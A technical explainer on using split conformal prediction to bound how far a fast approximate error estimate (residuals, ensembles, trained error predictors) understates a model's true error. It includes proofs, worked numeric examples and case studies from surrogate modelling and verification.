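# Conformal prediction for bounding the gap between an approximate and a true model error

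## True error, approximate error and the need for a bound

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting an error margin on a model's predictions. It requires a sample of past cases with known answers but no assumptions about how the model works or how the data are distributed. People mostly use it to put an interval around a prediction such as a house price or a temperature. It can also bound how far a quickly computed estimate of a model's error falls below the true error. This helps anyone who must judge a model on many inputs but can check only a few of them.

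A typical model under test is a neural network that predicts the flow of air around a wing section. The network takes milliseconds on a new shape, while a conventional flow solver can take minutes to hours, according to Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) in *NeuroForge*. The network's parameters stay fixed during testing. Its true error on a particular input is the distance, expressed as one number, between its output and a trusted reference, which may be a full simulation, an experiment or a human rating. To learn the true error for a new wing section, an engineer has to run the solver, and then no longer needs the network's answer. Evaluators therefore use an approximate error, which they can compute without the reference and which should track the true error. The gap is the true error minus the approximate error. A positive gap is the harmful kind, because the model is then worse than the approximate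 error suggests.

### Where approximate errors come from

An evaluator can insert a predicted flow field into the equation that governs the flow and measure the difference between the two sides, called the residual. A large residual is reason to suspect that the prediction is wrong, but its size need not match the size of the error.

A trained error predictor is a second model, fitted to cases with known errors, that predicts the error at a given input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes a closely related function, fitted alongside the main model, that estimates how much the true answers vary at a given input.

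Measuring disagreement within an ensemble requires several versions of the model, usually trained from different random starting points. Where their outputs differ widely, at least some must be wrong. Close agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because all the versions may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

For text, the trusted reference is often a panel of human raters, whose time is expensive. A language-model judge grades the output in their place, and an evaluator can convert its grade into an approximate error.

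The word "surrogate" causes confusion in this literature. Jabbary and Ghanavati use it for the neural network, because the network replaces a flow solver, and so do Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025) in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*. Statisticians also use it for a measurement that is easier to obtain than the one it replaces, as when a clinical trial records blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. In that sense the approximate error is a surrogate too, but it approximates the model's error, whereas the model approximates the world. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) separates the two by defining the error as the difference between the exact solution and the network's output, then deriving a separate estimate of that difference from the residual. A model's accuracy implies nothing about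 the accuracy of its approximate error, which can be right on every input even when the model is poor.

### Why correlation is not enough

Developers of an error signal usually defend it by showing that, over a test set, inputs with a high approximate error also tend to have a high true error. This correlation is reasonable to check, but it does not support a claim about the next input.

Suppose an evaluator measures the true and approximate errors on 1,000 inputs, and the approximate errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two errors are equal on 990 inputs. The other ten inputs are among the hundred with the lowest approximate errors, all below 0.1, but each has a true error of 0.95. The correlation over the whole set is still about 0.95, which most people would consider good. Yet if a user accepts only outputs with an approximate error below 0.1, about 10% of the accepted outputs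 will be badly wrong.

Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying every approximate error by a thousand leaves it unchanged. Mismatches this large occur in practice. For one class of diffusion equations, Fanaskov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Astral*, found residuals of order 1 where the true errors were of order 0.001. A rank correlation compares only the rankings in the two lists, so it discards even more information about size.

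The correlation also depends on the set of cases, not only on the signal. Jabbary and Ghanavati computed the rank correlation between residual and true error for three kinds of network and found values from about 0.40 to 0.85. They attribute the highest value partly to the wide spread of that network's errors, since errors that differ greatly are easy to rank. Their strongest network had a correlation of 0.61. They used the residual to rank cases and conformal calibration to set the bound, which seems the right choice. Their calibrated bands for that network reached a coverage of 0.902 against a target of 0.90.

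### Two uses of a bound

An engineer with one prediction on the screen has to accept it or reject it. Gopakumar and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for neural solvers: if the predicted error exceeds a threshold, the numerical solver takes over and its result joins the training data. (Their own threshold applies to the residual, so it limits the violation of the equation and not the true error.)

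Some decisions of this kind need only a ranking. If the budget allows the solver to recompute one case in ten, it makes sense to send it the tenth that look worst. Jabbary and Ghanavati tested this policy with a score that combined the residual with the spread of an ensemble. It achieved about 91% of the error reduction available to an oracle, a rule that knows the true errors, while the residual alone achieved about 67%. But a ranking cannot show that even the best-looking case is good enough. An engineer who can tolerate an error of at most 5% has to compare that tolerance with an upper limit on the true error, in the same units. Adding a bound on the gap to the approximate error gives that limit.

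The other use is to steer a search for inputs on which the model does badly. There may be millions of candidates, but the approximate error is fast enough to compute for all of them, and the evaluator can then check only the most likely failures against the reference. Several methods for building training sets already work this way. *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* (2026) uses the residual to choose which inputs to simulate next, and *PDE/PDF-informed adaptive sampling for efficient non-intrusive surrogate modelling* (2019) uses it to place new samples where the approximation looks weakest. Deciding where to look again requires only a ranking. *Physics-Informed Residuals for Adaptive Mesh Refinement in Finite-Difference PDE Solvers* (2026) uses residuals to decide where a computational grid needs finer cells, and explicitly states that it does not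 provide a certified estimate of the error.

During a search, the evaluator needs a bound to draw conclusions without the reference. Dismissing a candidate as harmless requires an upper limit on its true error that is below the tolerance, while recording it as a failure requires a lower limit that is above the tolerance. The lower limit depends on a bound on how far the approximate error may overstate the true one. The search also generates its own inputs and selects for unusual errors, so a sample of ordinary inputs may be a poor guide to them. The engineer with a single prediction may not face this difficulty.

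### The statistical vocabulary

Saying when a sample is a good guide requires some statistical terms. A distribution describes which values can occur and how often each does. For wing sections, the input distribution is the mix of shapes, speeds and angles that the model will be given. The gaps on those inputs also have a distribution. Independent sampling means drawing each input from the same distribution without regard to earlier draws, as with repeated throws of one die.

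The 0.9 quantile of the gap is the smallest value that at least 90% of gaps do not exceed. It is found nine tenths of the way up a list of the gaps sorted from smallest to largest. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the 0.9 quantile is 0, because 990 of the gaps are 0, and the 0.995 quantile is about 0.9. Neither value can be inferred from the correlation of 0.95. A user who accepts one failure in ten therefore needs no margin, but protection against the ten bad inputs requires a margin so wide that the approximate error becomes nearly useless.

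In practice nobody knows the distribution of the gap, so the evaluator has to estimate the cut-off from a calibration set, a modest number of inputs for which both the approximate and the true error are known. These inputs must not have been used to fit the model or the error signal. A network usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, so gaps measured on training examples would tend to be too small.

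The calibration inputs and the new input must also be exchangeable, which means that they are equally likely to appear in any order. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are the standard example, because every order of the 52 cards has the same probability. The cards are not independent, since once the queen of hearts has been dealt, no later card can be the queen of hearts. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, give another example, in which one person writes the observed values on tiles, shakes them in a bag and hands the bag to someone else. If the values are exchangeable, the second person can do no better at reconstructing the original order than by drawing tiles at random.

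A tester might measure the model's error on a wing shape, alter the shape slightly and measure again, each time continuing from whichever shape gave the larger error. The errors will tend to rise, so the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8 is much more likely than 8, 5, 3, 2. The errors are therefore not exchangeable, because the probability of the same values depends on their order. The newest error tends to be among the largest so far because the tester chose the input after seeing the previous results.

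Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but the cards show that the reverse does not hold. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, notes that machine learning usually assumes independent draws from one distribution, whereas conformal prediction relies on exchangeability. Because exchangeability is enough, an evaluator with an archive of 5,000 inputs can pick 200 at random, obtain their true errors and treat them as exchangeable with another random pick from the remainder, however the archive was assembled. The conformal guarantee relies on the new gap being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration gaps, which is true if the gaps are exchangeable and no two are equal.

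### Where the method came from

Conformal prediction grew out of an attempt to measure how far a single classification can be trusted. In 1998 Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published *Learning by Transduction*, which dealt with the support-vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a usually small number of training examples, the support vectors. The classifier worked well but gave no usable estimate of its accuracy on an individual example. Their procedure adds the new example to the data twice, once under each label, and counts the support vectors each time. If the count under the rejected label is small, confidence in the chosen label is high. In a test on handwritten 2s and 7s, typical confidences were between 90% and 95%. This early version handled only two classes and assumed independent sampling, but its proof already worked by averaging over all orderings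 of the data. The idea draws on earlier work in the theory of random sequences, which Vovk studied under the influence of Andrei Kolmogorov, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. Papadopoulos and co-workers described the variant with a separate calibration set in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the general mathematical framework in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

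### Notation

Let x be an input, e(x) the true error of the model under test on x, and ê(x) the approximate error. The gap is e(x) − ê(x). The calibration set contains n inputs with known e and ê, and α is the failure rate that the user accepts, for example 0.1 for a 90% bound. The aim is to find a margin q such that, for a new input x,

P( e(x) ≤ ê(x) + q ) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability P refers to repeated use of the whole procedure, with a new calibration set and a new input each time. Conformal prediction computes q from the n calibration gaps and α alone.

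## How a calibration sample produces a guarantee

Evaluators usually compute the margin q with split conformal prediction, the variant that keeps the calibration set separate from the data used to build the error signal. The procedure and its proof are the same for any nonconformity score, a number meant to be larger when a case looks worse. To bound the gap, the evaluator uses the gap itself as the score.

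### The algorithm

1. Choose a score function s, which takes an input x and a value e for its true error and returns a number. Do not use the calibration data for this choice.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration inputs from its measured true error.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Compute (1 − α)(n + 1) and round up to a whole number k. Set q to the k-th smallest score, or to infinity if k is larger than n.
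5. For a new input x, report all values e for which s(x, e) ≤ q.

If the score is the gap, s(x, e) = e − ê(x), step 5 yields all values up to ê(x) + q, which is an upper limit on the true error. The evaluator carries out the first four steps once, and each new input then requires only one evaluation of the error signal.

Suppose that an engineer has 19 calibration gaps, already sorted:

−0.09, −0.07, −0.05, −0.04, −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.24

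At α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th score gives q = 0.17. If the approximate error of a new wing section is 0.30, the engineer can report a true error of at most 0.47. At α = 0.05, k is 19, so q rises to 0.24 and the bound to 0.54. At α = 0.01, k is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, rounded up to 20. There is no 20th score, so the bound is infinite.

A finite bound requires k to be no larger than n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. The minimum is 9 calibration inputs for a 90% bound, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With only the minimum number, q is the largest calibration score, so a single extreme case determines the margin.

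### Why the bound holds

Suppose the new wing section has a gap of 0.11, which the engineer cannot see. With the 19 calibration gaps, this makes 20 values. If the 20 cases are exchangeable, each value was equally likely to belong to the new case, with the other 19 forming the calibration set. So it is enough to count how many of the 20 possible assignments would have broken the 90% bound.

If the new gap had been 0.24 or 0.17, the 18th smallest of the other 19 would have been 0.13, and the bound would have failed. If it had been 0.13 or any of the smaller values, the 18th smallest of the others would have been 0.17, and the bound would have held. The bound therefore fails in two of the 20 possible assignments, or 10%.

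The general proof uses the same reasoning. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and let Sₙ₊₁ be the new input's score, computed from its true error. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

1. *The n + 1 scores are exchangeable.* The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable by assumption. The same fixed function turns each case into a score, so reordering the cases only reorders the scores.
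2. *The new score has rank r with probability 1/(n + 1), for every r from 1 to n + 1.* All orderings of the scores are equally likely, so the new score is as likely to be the smallest as the largest or anything in between.
3. *The new score has rank k or lower with probability k/(n + 1).* This adds up k of the equal probabilities.
4. *The new score has rank k or lower exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q.* If its rank is at most k, then at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and q is one of them.
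5. *k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α.* Rounding (1 − α)(n + 1) up to k cannot make it smaller.

Therefore P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α. If k equals n + 1, then q is infinite and the bound holds trivially.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, and so less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage. Without ties the coverage therefore lies between two limits:

1 − α ≤ P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 19 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, the coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%. With 25 inputs, k is 24 and the coverage is 24/26, about 92.3%. With 500 inputs, it cannot exceed 90.2%. These figures are averages over calibration sets as well as new inputs, so the margin from one set may have higher or lower coverage.

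Ties do not affect the lower limit. Breaking them at random makes all ranks equally likely again, and a new score that ties with q still satisfies the bound. But ties can push coverage above the upper limit. In the earlier example, 990 of the 1,000 gaps were exactly 0. If an evaluator calibrates on 99 of the 1,000 inputs at α = 0.1, q is almost certain to be 0, and the bound then covers about 99% of new inputs, although the upper limit is 91%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* mentions a randomized rule for ties that restores the upper limit, and adds that people usually ignore it in practice. Ignoring it seems reasonable for an error bound, since the bound then holds more often than required.

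### What the proof does not assume

Only lines 1 and 2 of the proof use exchangeability. The remaining lines are about positions in a list and hold for any list of distinct numbers. The tester who kept altering a wing shape to raise the error violated exchangeability, so the proof does not apply to that search.

The proof depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds regardless of how the model works or how accurate it is. The gaps need not follow a bell curve or even have a finite average. If the engineer cubed each gap, the 18th score would be 0.17³ instead of 0.17, and solving for the true error would still give a limit of 0.47.

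The error signal does not have to be informative either. If an evaluator set ê(x) to 0 for every input, the gap would equal the true error, and q would be a high quantile of the true errors in the calibration set. The bound would hold at the promised rate, but it would be the same for every input, so it could not help the engineer decide which predictions to accept. A signal that returned random numbers between 0 and 100 would also give a valid bound. But if the true errors were all below 1, most of the limits would be far above them, and a lower limit would not indicate a better prediction. Shafer and Vovk distinguish validity from efficiency. Validity means that the bound holds at the promised rate, and it requires only exchangeability. Efficiency, which here means a limit low enough to be useful, depends on the distribution of the data and on the score.

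### Why n + 1 and not n

The 0.9 quantile of the n calibration scores can be too low a threshold, because the new score is another draw from the same source and, without ties, exceeds all n of them with probability 1/(n + 1). Exchangeability justifies comparing the new score with the 0.9 quantile of all n + 1 scores, including itself. The engineer cannot compute that quantile, because the new score is unknown. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a "replacement lemma" that removes this difficulty. The new score is at or below the (1 − α) quantile of all n + 1 scores exactly when it is at or below the quantile of the n known scores at the slightly higher level (1 − α)(1 + 1/n). This restates line 4 of the proof in terms of quantiles.

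The correction matters most in small samples. With 10 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, the uncorrected rule picks the 9th score, which covers a new case with probability 9/11, about 82%. The corrected rule picks the 10th, which gives coverage of 10/11, about 91%. With 1,000 inputs, the uncorrected coverage is 900/1,001, about 89.9%, which is already close to the 90% target.

In the example with 19 gaps, both rules choose the same score at α = 0.1 and at α = 0.05. At α = 0.01 the uncorrected rule gives 0.24 as a 99% bound, but the real coverage is 19/20, or 95%. The corrected rule gives an infinite bound because no finite margin would be safe for every distribution. Suppose that one input in twenty has an enormous gap and all the others have a gap of 0. With probability 0.95¹⁹, about 38%, a calibration set of 19 independent draws contains none of the bad inputs, and the engineer has to compute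 a margin from 19 zeros. The next input is bad with probability 5%, and if its gap is large enough, it exceeds any finite margin the engineer could have computed. Both events occur together in about 1.9% of all uses, nearly twice the 1% that the engineer wanted to allow. A finite 99% bound from 19 cases therefore requires an assumption about how large the gaps can become.

The same "+1" appears if the engineer asks instead how unusual a particular gap would be. The conformal p-value of a candidate gap is

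p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1).

For a gap of 0.20, only one calibration score, 0.24, is at least as large, so p = (1 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.10. Split conformal prediction excludes values with p ≤ α, so at α = 0.1 it excludes 0.20, which agrees with q = 0.17. The added 1 in the numerator counts the new case itself. Without it, a gap of 0.30 would have a p-value of zero, which would mean treating it as impossible after only 19 observations. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this p-value to present the method as a permutation test, which compares the observed data with all possible reorderings of it. They add that statisticians commonly omitted the corresponding "+1" in permutation tests that sample reorderings at random, until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that this can produce far more false alarms than the stated rate.

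### Why the score must come first

Line 1 of the proof requires the score to be a fixed function. Suppose the engineer fits a flexible error predictor to the calibration inputs, and it reproduces their true errors perfectly. All 19 gaps are then 0, and so is q, however large the gaps are on new inputs. Because the score was fitted to the calibration cases but not to the new case, the calibration scores and the new score are no longer exchangeable.

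Building the score on separate data avoids this. The formal condition is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable given the separate data. A random split ensures this if all the cases, including the new one, were exchangeable to begin with. The engineer may use the separate data in any way, for instance to compare fifty error predictors and keep the best.

When calibration requires separate data, a case used to build the error signal cannot also be used for calibration, which is a drawback if true errors are hard to obtain. Full conformal prediction uses every case for both. The engineer supposes a value for the unknown true error, adds the new input with that value to the data, refits the error predictor on all n + 1 cases and computes their scores. The supposed value belongs in the reported set if the new case's score does not exceed the (1 − α) quantile of the n + 1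 scores. If the supposed value is the actual one and the fitting procedure ignores the order of the data, the fit treats all cases alike, so the scores are exchangeable. However, every supposed value requires a new fit, and a numerical error has infinitely many possible values. Some methods, such as linear regression, have shortcuts, but refitting a large neural network usually takes too much computation, and most applications use the split version.

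### Choosing among several scores

Using the calibration set to choose among error signals can invalidate the guarantee. An evaluator with several signals, none of them fitted to the calibration data, might compute q for each and keep the one with the tightest bound. Each signal on its own would give a valid bound, but the selected one may not, because a margin can be small by chance as well as because the signal is good.

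Suppose an evaluator uses nine calibration inputs at α = 0.1 to compute a margin for each of two signals, then keeps the smaller margin. Each margin is the largest of that signal's nine gaps. Assume that the gaps of both signals follow the same distribution and are independent of each other. The new gap breaks the smaller margin if it exceeds all nine gaps of either signal. The probability is 1/10 for each signal, and the new gap exceeds all 18 gaps with probability 1/19. The failure rate is therefore 1/10 + 1/10 − 1/19, or about 14.7% instead of the 10% the evaluator expected. With ten such signals, it rises to about 27%.

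In practice, candidate models usually resemble one another, which reduces the effect. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, measured this effect for ordinary prediction intervals by always selecting the model with the narrowest intervals. In one simulation with 100 calibration points and a target of 90%, coverage was 89.3% with two candidate models, which is within sampling error of the target, and 80.4% with 1,600. With 200 candidates, increasing the calibration points from 50 to 600 raised coverage from 79.1% to 88.1%.

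For independent draws there is also a theoretical limit on the damage, due to Yang and Kuchibhotla. With M candidates, coverage is at least

1 − α − [ √(½ log(2M)) + 1/3 − (1 − α)/√n ] / √n.

The limit worsens slowly as the number of candidates, M, grows, because it depends on M only through the square root of log M. But it is pessimistic. With 100 calibration points, it guarantees only 79% coverage for two candidates and 67% for 1,600, well below the coverage found in the simulation. An evaluator could lower α in advance to offset the possible loss, but with 100 points, even two candidates would require a negative α, which makes the bound infinite.

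Splitting the calibration set again is simpler. The evaluator selects a signal on one half and computes q on the other, and the original proof applies to the second half. Of the 19 cases in the example, ten could go to selection, leaving nine, the minimum for a 90% bound.

Liang and colleagues propose a correction that does not split the calibration set. They attribute the problem to selecting the model with the calibration cases but without the new case, and they correct it with full conformal prediction. For each possible value of the unknown quantity, they add the new case to the calibration set and select a model using all n + 1 cases. The value stays in the reported set if its score under the selected model is within the (1 − α) quantile of the n + 1 scores. When the value is the true one, the selection treats all n + 1 cases symmetrically, so each is equally likely to have a score above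 the quantile. At most a fraction α of the scores can be above it, so the true value is excluded with probability at most α. The candidate models do not change, so repeating the selection requires no refitting.

The computation is also shorter than this description suggests, because the new case can move each margin only a little. Suppose error signal A has the 19 gaps listed earlier, with the 17th at 0.13 and the 18th at 0.17, while signal B's 17th and 18th gaps are 0.15 and 0.19. Both signals have the same average over the 20 inputs, so the one with the smaller margin is tighter, and A is chosen with a margin of 0.17. But a small gap under B for the new case would lower B's margin to 0.15, and B might have been chosen instead, so it remains a competitor. If the new input has an approximate error of 0.30 under A and 0.34 under B, the uncorrected limit is 0.30 + 0.17 = 0.47. The repaired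 limit adds A's margin to the higher of the two approximate errors, which gives 0.34 + 0.17 = 0.51. If B's 17th gap had been 0.18, B could not have been chosen for any value of the new gap, and the limit would have stayed at 0.47.

Liang and colleagues also compared the methods on a public dataset of protein structures, with 400 candidate models, 500 calibration points and a target of 90%:

| Method | Coverage | Average interval width |
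|---|---|---|
| Select and calibrate on the same data, no correction | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Symmetric repair | 89.9% | 14.18 |
| Select on one half, calibrate on the other | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Lower α in advance | 99.2% | 19.76 |

The best single model, which nobody could have identified beforehand, had a width of 14.01. The standard error of the coverage figures is about 0.4 percentage points for the first three methods, so the uncorrected shortfall is real but modest. The repair increases width by about 5% compared with no correction, and splitting increases it a little more. With several hundred calibration points, the choice between the two matters little, and splitting is easier to explain and check. The repair is more attractive when true errors are so hard to obtain that half a calibration set would be too small.

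Informal selection damages the guarantee in the same way. An evaluator who plots the calibration gaps, dislikes the margin and switches to the ratio e(x)/ê(x) has used the calibration set to choose between two scores, even if the write-up mentions only one.

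## Calibrating the approximate error against measured error

An evaluator can use a score that compares the measured and approximate errors, for instance their difference or ratio. The choice of score determines the form of the bound.

For a model that outputs a single number, the usual prediction interval already bounds the error. Its simplest score is the absolute difference between the correct value and the prediction, and *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) also starts from this score. The difference is the true error e, so giving an interval of ±q around the prediction is equivalent to claiming that e is at most q. This bound is the same for every input, but including the approximate error ê in the score allows it to vary.

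### Additive bounds

With the gap as the score, the upper bound is, as before,

e(x) ≤ ê(x) + q.

In the example with 19 calibration gaps, q is 0.17 at α = 0.1. An input with an approximate error of 0.20 therefore has a true error of at most 0.37 at the 90% level.

To certify that a suspected failure is real, the evaluator needs a lower limit. The score is then ê − e, which is large when the signal overstates the error. If q′ is the k-th smallest of these reversed gaps, the condition ê(x) − e ≤ q′ gives

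e(x) ≥ ê(x) − q′.

The reversed gaps in the example run from −0.24 to 0.09, and the 18th smallest is 0.07. The input with an approximate error of 0.20 therefore has a true error of at least 0.13, again at the 90% level.

Suppose the engineer can tolerate a true error of 0.25. She can use the upper bound to dismiss any input with an approximate error of 0.08 or less, and the lower bound to record a failure when the approximate error exceeds 0.32. She has to send anything in between to the solver.

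Each limit may fail on 10% of inputs, so one or the other may fail on up to 20%. An evaluator who wants both limits to hold together for 90% of inputs can use the absolute gap as the score. Its 18th value is also 0.17, which puts the true error between 0.03 and 0.37. Alternatively, she can allow each limit a 5% failure rate, which gives margins of 0.24 above and 0.09 below, and an interval from 0.11 to 0.44.

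If only one limit matters, a one-sided score is better. Using the absolute gap reduces the lower limit from 0.13 to 0.03 because it also accounts for understated errors, which are irrelevant to someone certifying a failure. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) uses a one-sided score because the user pursues a proposed design only if its true performance is certifiably above a threshold, so only overestimates by the fast model do harm.

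*RRISE* (2026) uses the same method to calibrate a lower limit on the probability that a classifier's answer stays the same under random noise. Measuring this probability takes many noisy trials, while a trained estimator predicts it immediately. The trials yield only a confidence limit, which fails with probability β. If the calibration fails with probability γ, the final bound holds with probability at least 1 − β − γ.

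An additive margin suits a gap that varies by about the same amount everywhere. If the gap grows with the error, a single margin will be too wide for good predictions and too narrow for bad ones.

### An early use in verification

In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) applied a two-sided additive bound to a closely related problem. They tested simulated control systems, including a lane-keeping assistant and an F-16 autopilot, against formal requirements such as staying above the ground. Each simulation has a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. Nobody can simulate every starting condition, so they fitted a fast regression model to predict the robustness. The prediction corresponds to ê and the simulated robustness to e.

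In most tests, the procedure draws 100 random starting conditions from a region and simulates them. It fits the regression model to half of the results and computes a margin d from the absolute prediction errors on the other half. It then finds the model's lowest and highest predictions in the region. If the lowest prediction minus d is above zero, the region counts as safe, meaning that a random starting condition from it meets the requirement with at least 95% probability. If the highest prediction plus d is below zero, the region counts as unsafe. Otherwise, the procedure splits the region and repeats the process with new simulations in each part.

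For a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the procedure classified 88.7% of the starting conditions as safe and 11.3% as unsafe. It needed 364 regions with 100 simulations each, or at least 36,400 runs. For the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, it classified 3.9% as safe and 96.1% as unsafe, which matched direct simulation less closely than in the other cases. Fan and colleagues attribute this to an irregular robustness function that the regression model could not fit. The procedure also labelled a region unsafe if it had become too small to split and contained a single counterexample, so that label did not always have a 95% guarantee.

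The results for a simulated diabetes patient are harder to accept. They rest on ten simulations per region, which leaves five for calibration. At the 95% level, k is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, rounded up to 6, but there are only five scores. The margin should therefore have been infinite, as it would be even if all ten simulations were used for calibration. Fan and colleagues write that their method can give the required guarantee with any number of samples, but with so few, only an infinite interval can provide it. For a patient who eats five meals a day, the procedure classified the whole region as safe, although 6.6% of it was unsafe according to their reference data. If all starting conditions are equally likely, that exceeds the 5% the guarantee allows.

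They also named the constant margin as a weakness and suggested margins that vary with the input.

### Ratio bounds

The simplest varying margin comes from the score e/ê, provided that ê is positive. The condition e/ê(x) ≤ q gives

e(x) ≤ q · ê(x).

If the 18th of 19 ratios is 1.5, the limit is 0.03 for an approximate error of 0.02 and 3 for an approximate error of 2. The additive margin of 0.17 would give limits of 0.19 and 2.17. The ratio bound suits a gap that grows in proportion to the approximate error, for example when a signal is typically wrong by some percentage.

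The two errors need not have the same units. Multiplying every ê by a thousand divides every ratio, and therefore q, by a thousand, so the limits stay the same. For the diffusion equations, with residuals of order 1 and true errors of order 0.001, a ratio score would correct for the difference in scale, and the limits would be useful if the ratio of true error to residual were similar across inputs.

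Approximate errors at or near zero cause two problems. First, a few very small values in the calibration set can inflate the limit for every new input. If two of the 19 calibration inputs have an approximate error of 0.001 but true errors of 0.04 and 0.05, their ratios are 40 and 50. If all the other ratios are lower, q is 40, and the limit for every new input is 40 times its approximate error. Second, a new input with an approximate error of exactly 0 has a limit of 0 for any finite q, so the bound fails unless its true error is also 0. Such failures count towards the permitted 10%, but they affect the inputs that a user is most likely to trust.

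A common-sense remedy is to add a small constant c to the denominator. The score e/(ê + c) gives the limit q · (ê(x) + c), which is nearly constant for small approximate errors and nearly proportional for large ones. The evaluator has to choose c without looking at the calibration data.

Tan, Dietschreit and Gómez-Bombarelli (2024), in *Enhanced sampling of robust molecular datasets with uncertainty-based collective variables*, used the ratio score for a neural network that predicts the forces on the atoms of a small molecule. Their reference was a classical force field, a set of formulas for those forces. Their uncertainty measure compares the network's internal representation of an atomic configuration with those of the training configurations, and it is high for unfamiliar ones. It has no unit of force, so they needed a conversion. From two simulations at 500 and 1,200 kelvin they picked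 100 configurations at random, none of them used for training, and divided each average force error by the uncertainty. At α = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 101 = 95.95, so the conversion factor should be the 96th smallest ratio. (The formula printed in the paper yields 0.9595, which is the level of the quantile and not its value.)

Tan and colleagues then steered new simulations towards configurations with high uncertainty and added some of those above a cut-off to the training data. Calibration multiplied all the uncertainties by the same factor, which did not change their order, so it affected only the units in which they could state the cut-off. The steered configurations were also not exchangeable with the 100 random ones, so the 95% level does not carry over to them. They give no coverage figure in their text, so the study is better evidence that the conversion is easy than that the bound holds.

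Their uncertainty is a negative log-likelihood, which can in principle be zero or negative. A ratio bound is meaningless for such values, so anyone who copies the method should check for them. Their alternative measure, the spread of an ensemble, also needed calibrating, because two quantities with the same unit can differ greatly in size. They did not calibrate it because they considered it directly related to the true error.

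### Quantile-regression bounds

A ratio bound assumes the approximate error is right except for its scale. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* warns that an uncertainty estimate may not be directly related to the distribution's quantiles, and recommends estimating those quantiles directly where possible.

Quantile regression estimates a chosen quantile of the true error by training a function t(x) with an asymmetric penalty. For the 0.9 quantile, the penalty is 0.9 times the difference when the true error is above t(x) and 0.1 times the difference when it is below. Raising t slightly therefore reduces the penalty by 0.9 per unit for each case above it and increases the penalty by 0.1 per unit for each case below. These effects balance when 10% of the cases are above t, which is the definition of the 0.9 quantile. The function can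 use the input, the approximate error and anything else available without the reference.

The fitted quantile may still be wrong, so the evaluator calibrates it on separate cases with the score e − t(x). The result is

e(x) ≤ t(x) + q.

This is the additive bound with t in place of ê. The correction q is positive and raises every limit if t is too low on the calibration set, but is negative and lowers them if t is too high. For a two-sided bound, the evaluator fits a lower function t₁ and an upper function t₂, for example at the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. The score is the larger of t₁(x) − e and e − t₂(x), and the interval runs from t₁(x) − q to t₂(x) + q.

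This version suits a gap whose size or spread varies between kinds of input in ways that ê alone does not capture. It needs more cases with known true errors, because fitting t uses some of them, and it also requires more training. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*, Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024) trained three networks for quantile regression but needed only one for the absolute difference.

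Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification of a Normalizing Flow Surrogate*, compared fixed and adaptive margins on the same model of the beam at FACET-II, a particle accelerator facility in California. The beam has two electron bunches. The first, the drive bunch, creates a wake in a plasma that accelerates the second, the witness bunch. A full simulation of the beam is too slow for tuning the machine, so the researchers trained a neural network that predicts the beam from 37 machine settings in less than a second. For calibration and testing, they ran 1,000 new simulations with settings drawn at random from the training range.

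The fixed margin uses the absolute error of each predicted beam property. For peak current and for emittance, a measure of beam quality, the error is measured on the logarithm, so the margin is a factor. A factor of 2 means the simulated value lies between half and twice the prediction. The adaptive margin uses quantile regression, with two small tree-based models that estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of the signed error from the machine settings, the prediction and the spread of eight predicted beams. The fixed margins used half the simulations for calibration, while the adaptive margins used half to fit the percentiles and a quarter for calibration.

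| Beam property | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between bunches | ±7.0 µm | ±6.6 µm |
| Drive emittance, horizontal | factor 1.37 | factor 1.36 |
| Drive dispersion, horizontal | ±37.0 mm | ±24.0 mm |
| Drive peak current, from slices | factor 4.95 | factor 2.34 |
| Witness peak current, from slices | factor 2.88 | factor 2.00 |

Every margin had between 89.5% and 90.9% coverage on test data, against a target of 90%. The adaptive method barely helped with bunch distance and emittance, whose errors depend little on the settings. It helped most with the drive bunch's peak current, which the network tends to underestimate, with a median prediction of 0.43 times the simulated value. An adaptive margin can shift upwards to correct for this, while a fixed margin has to be symmetrical around the prediction.

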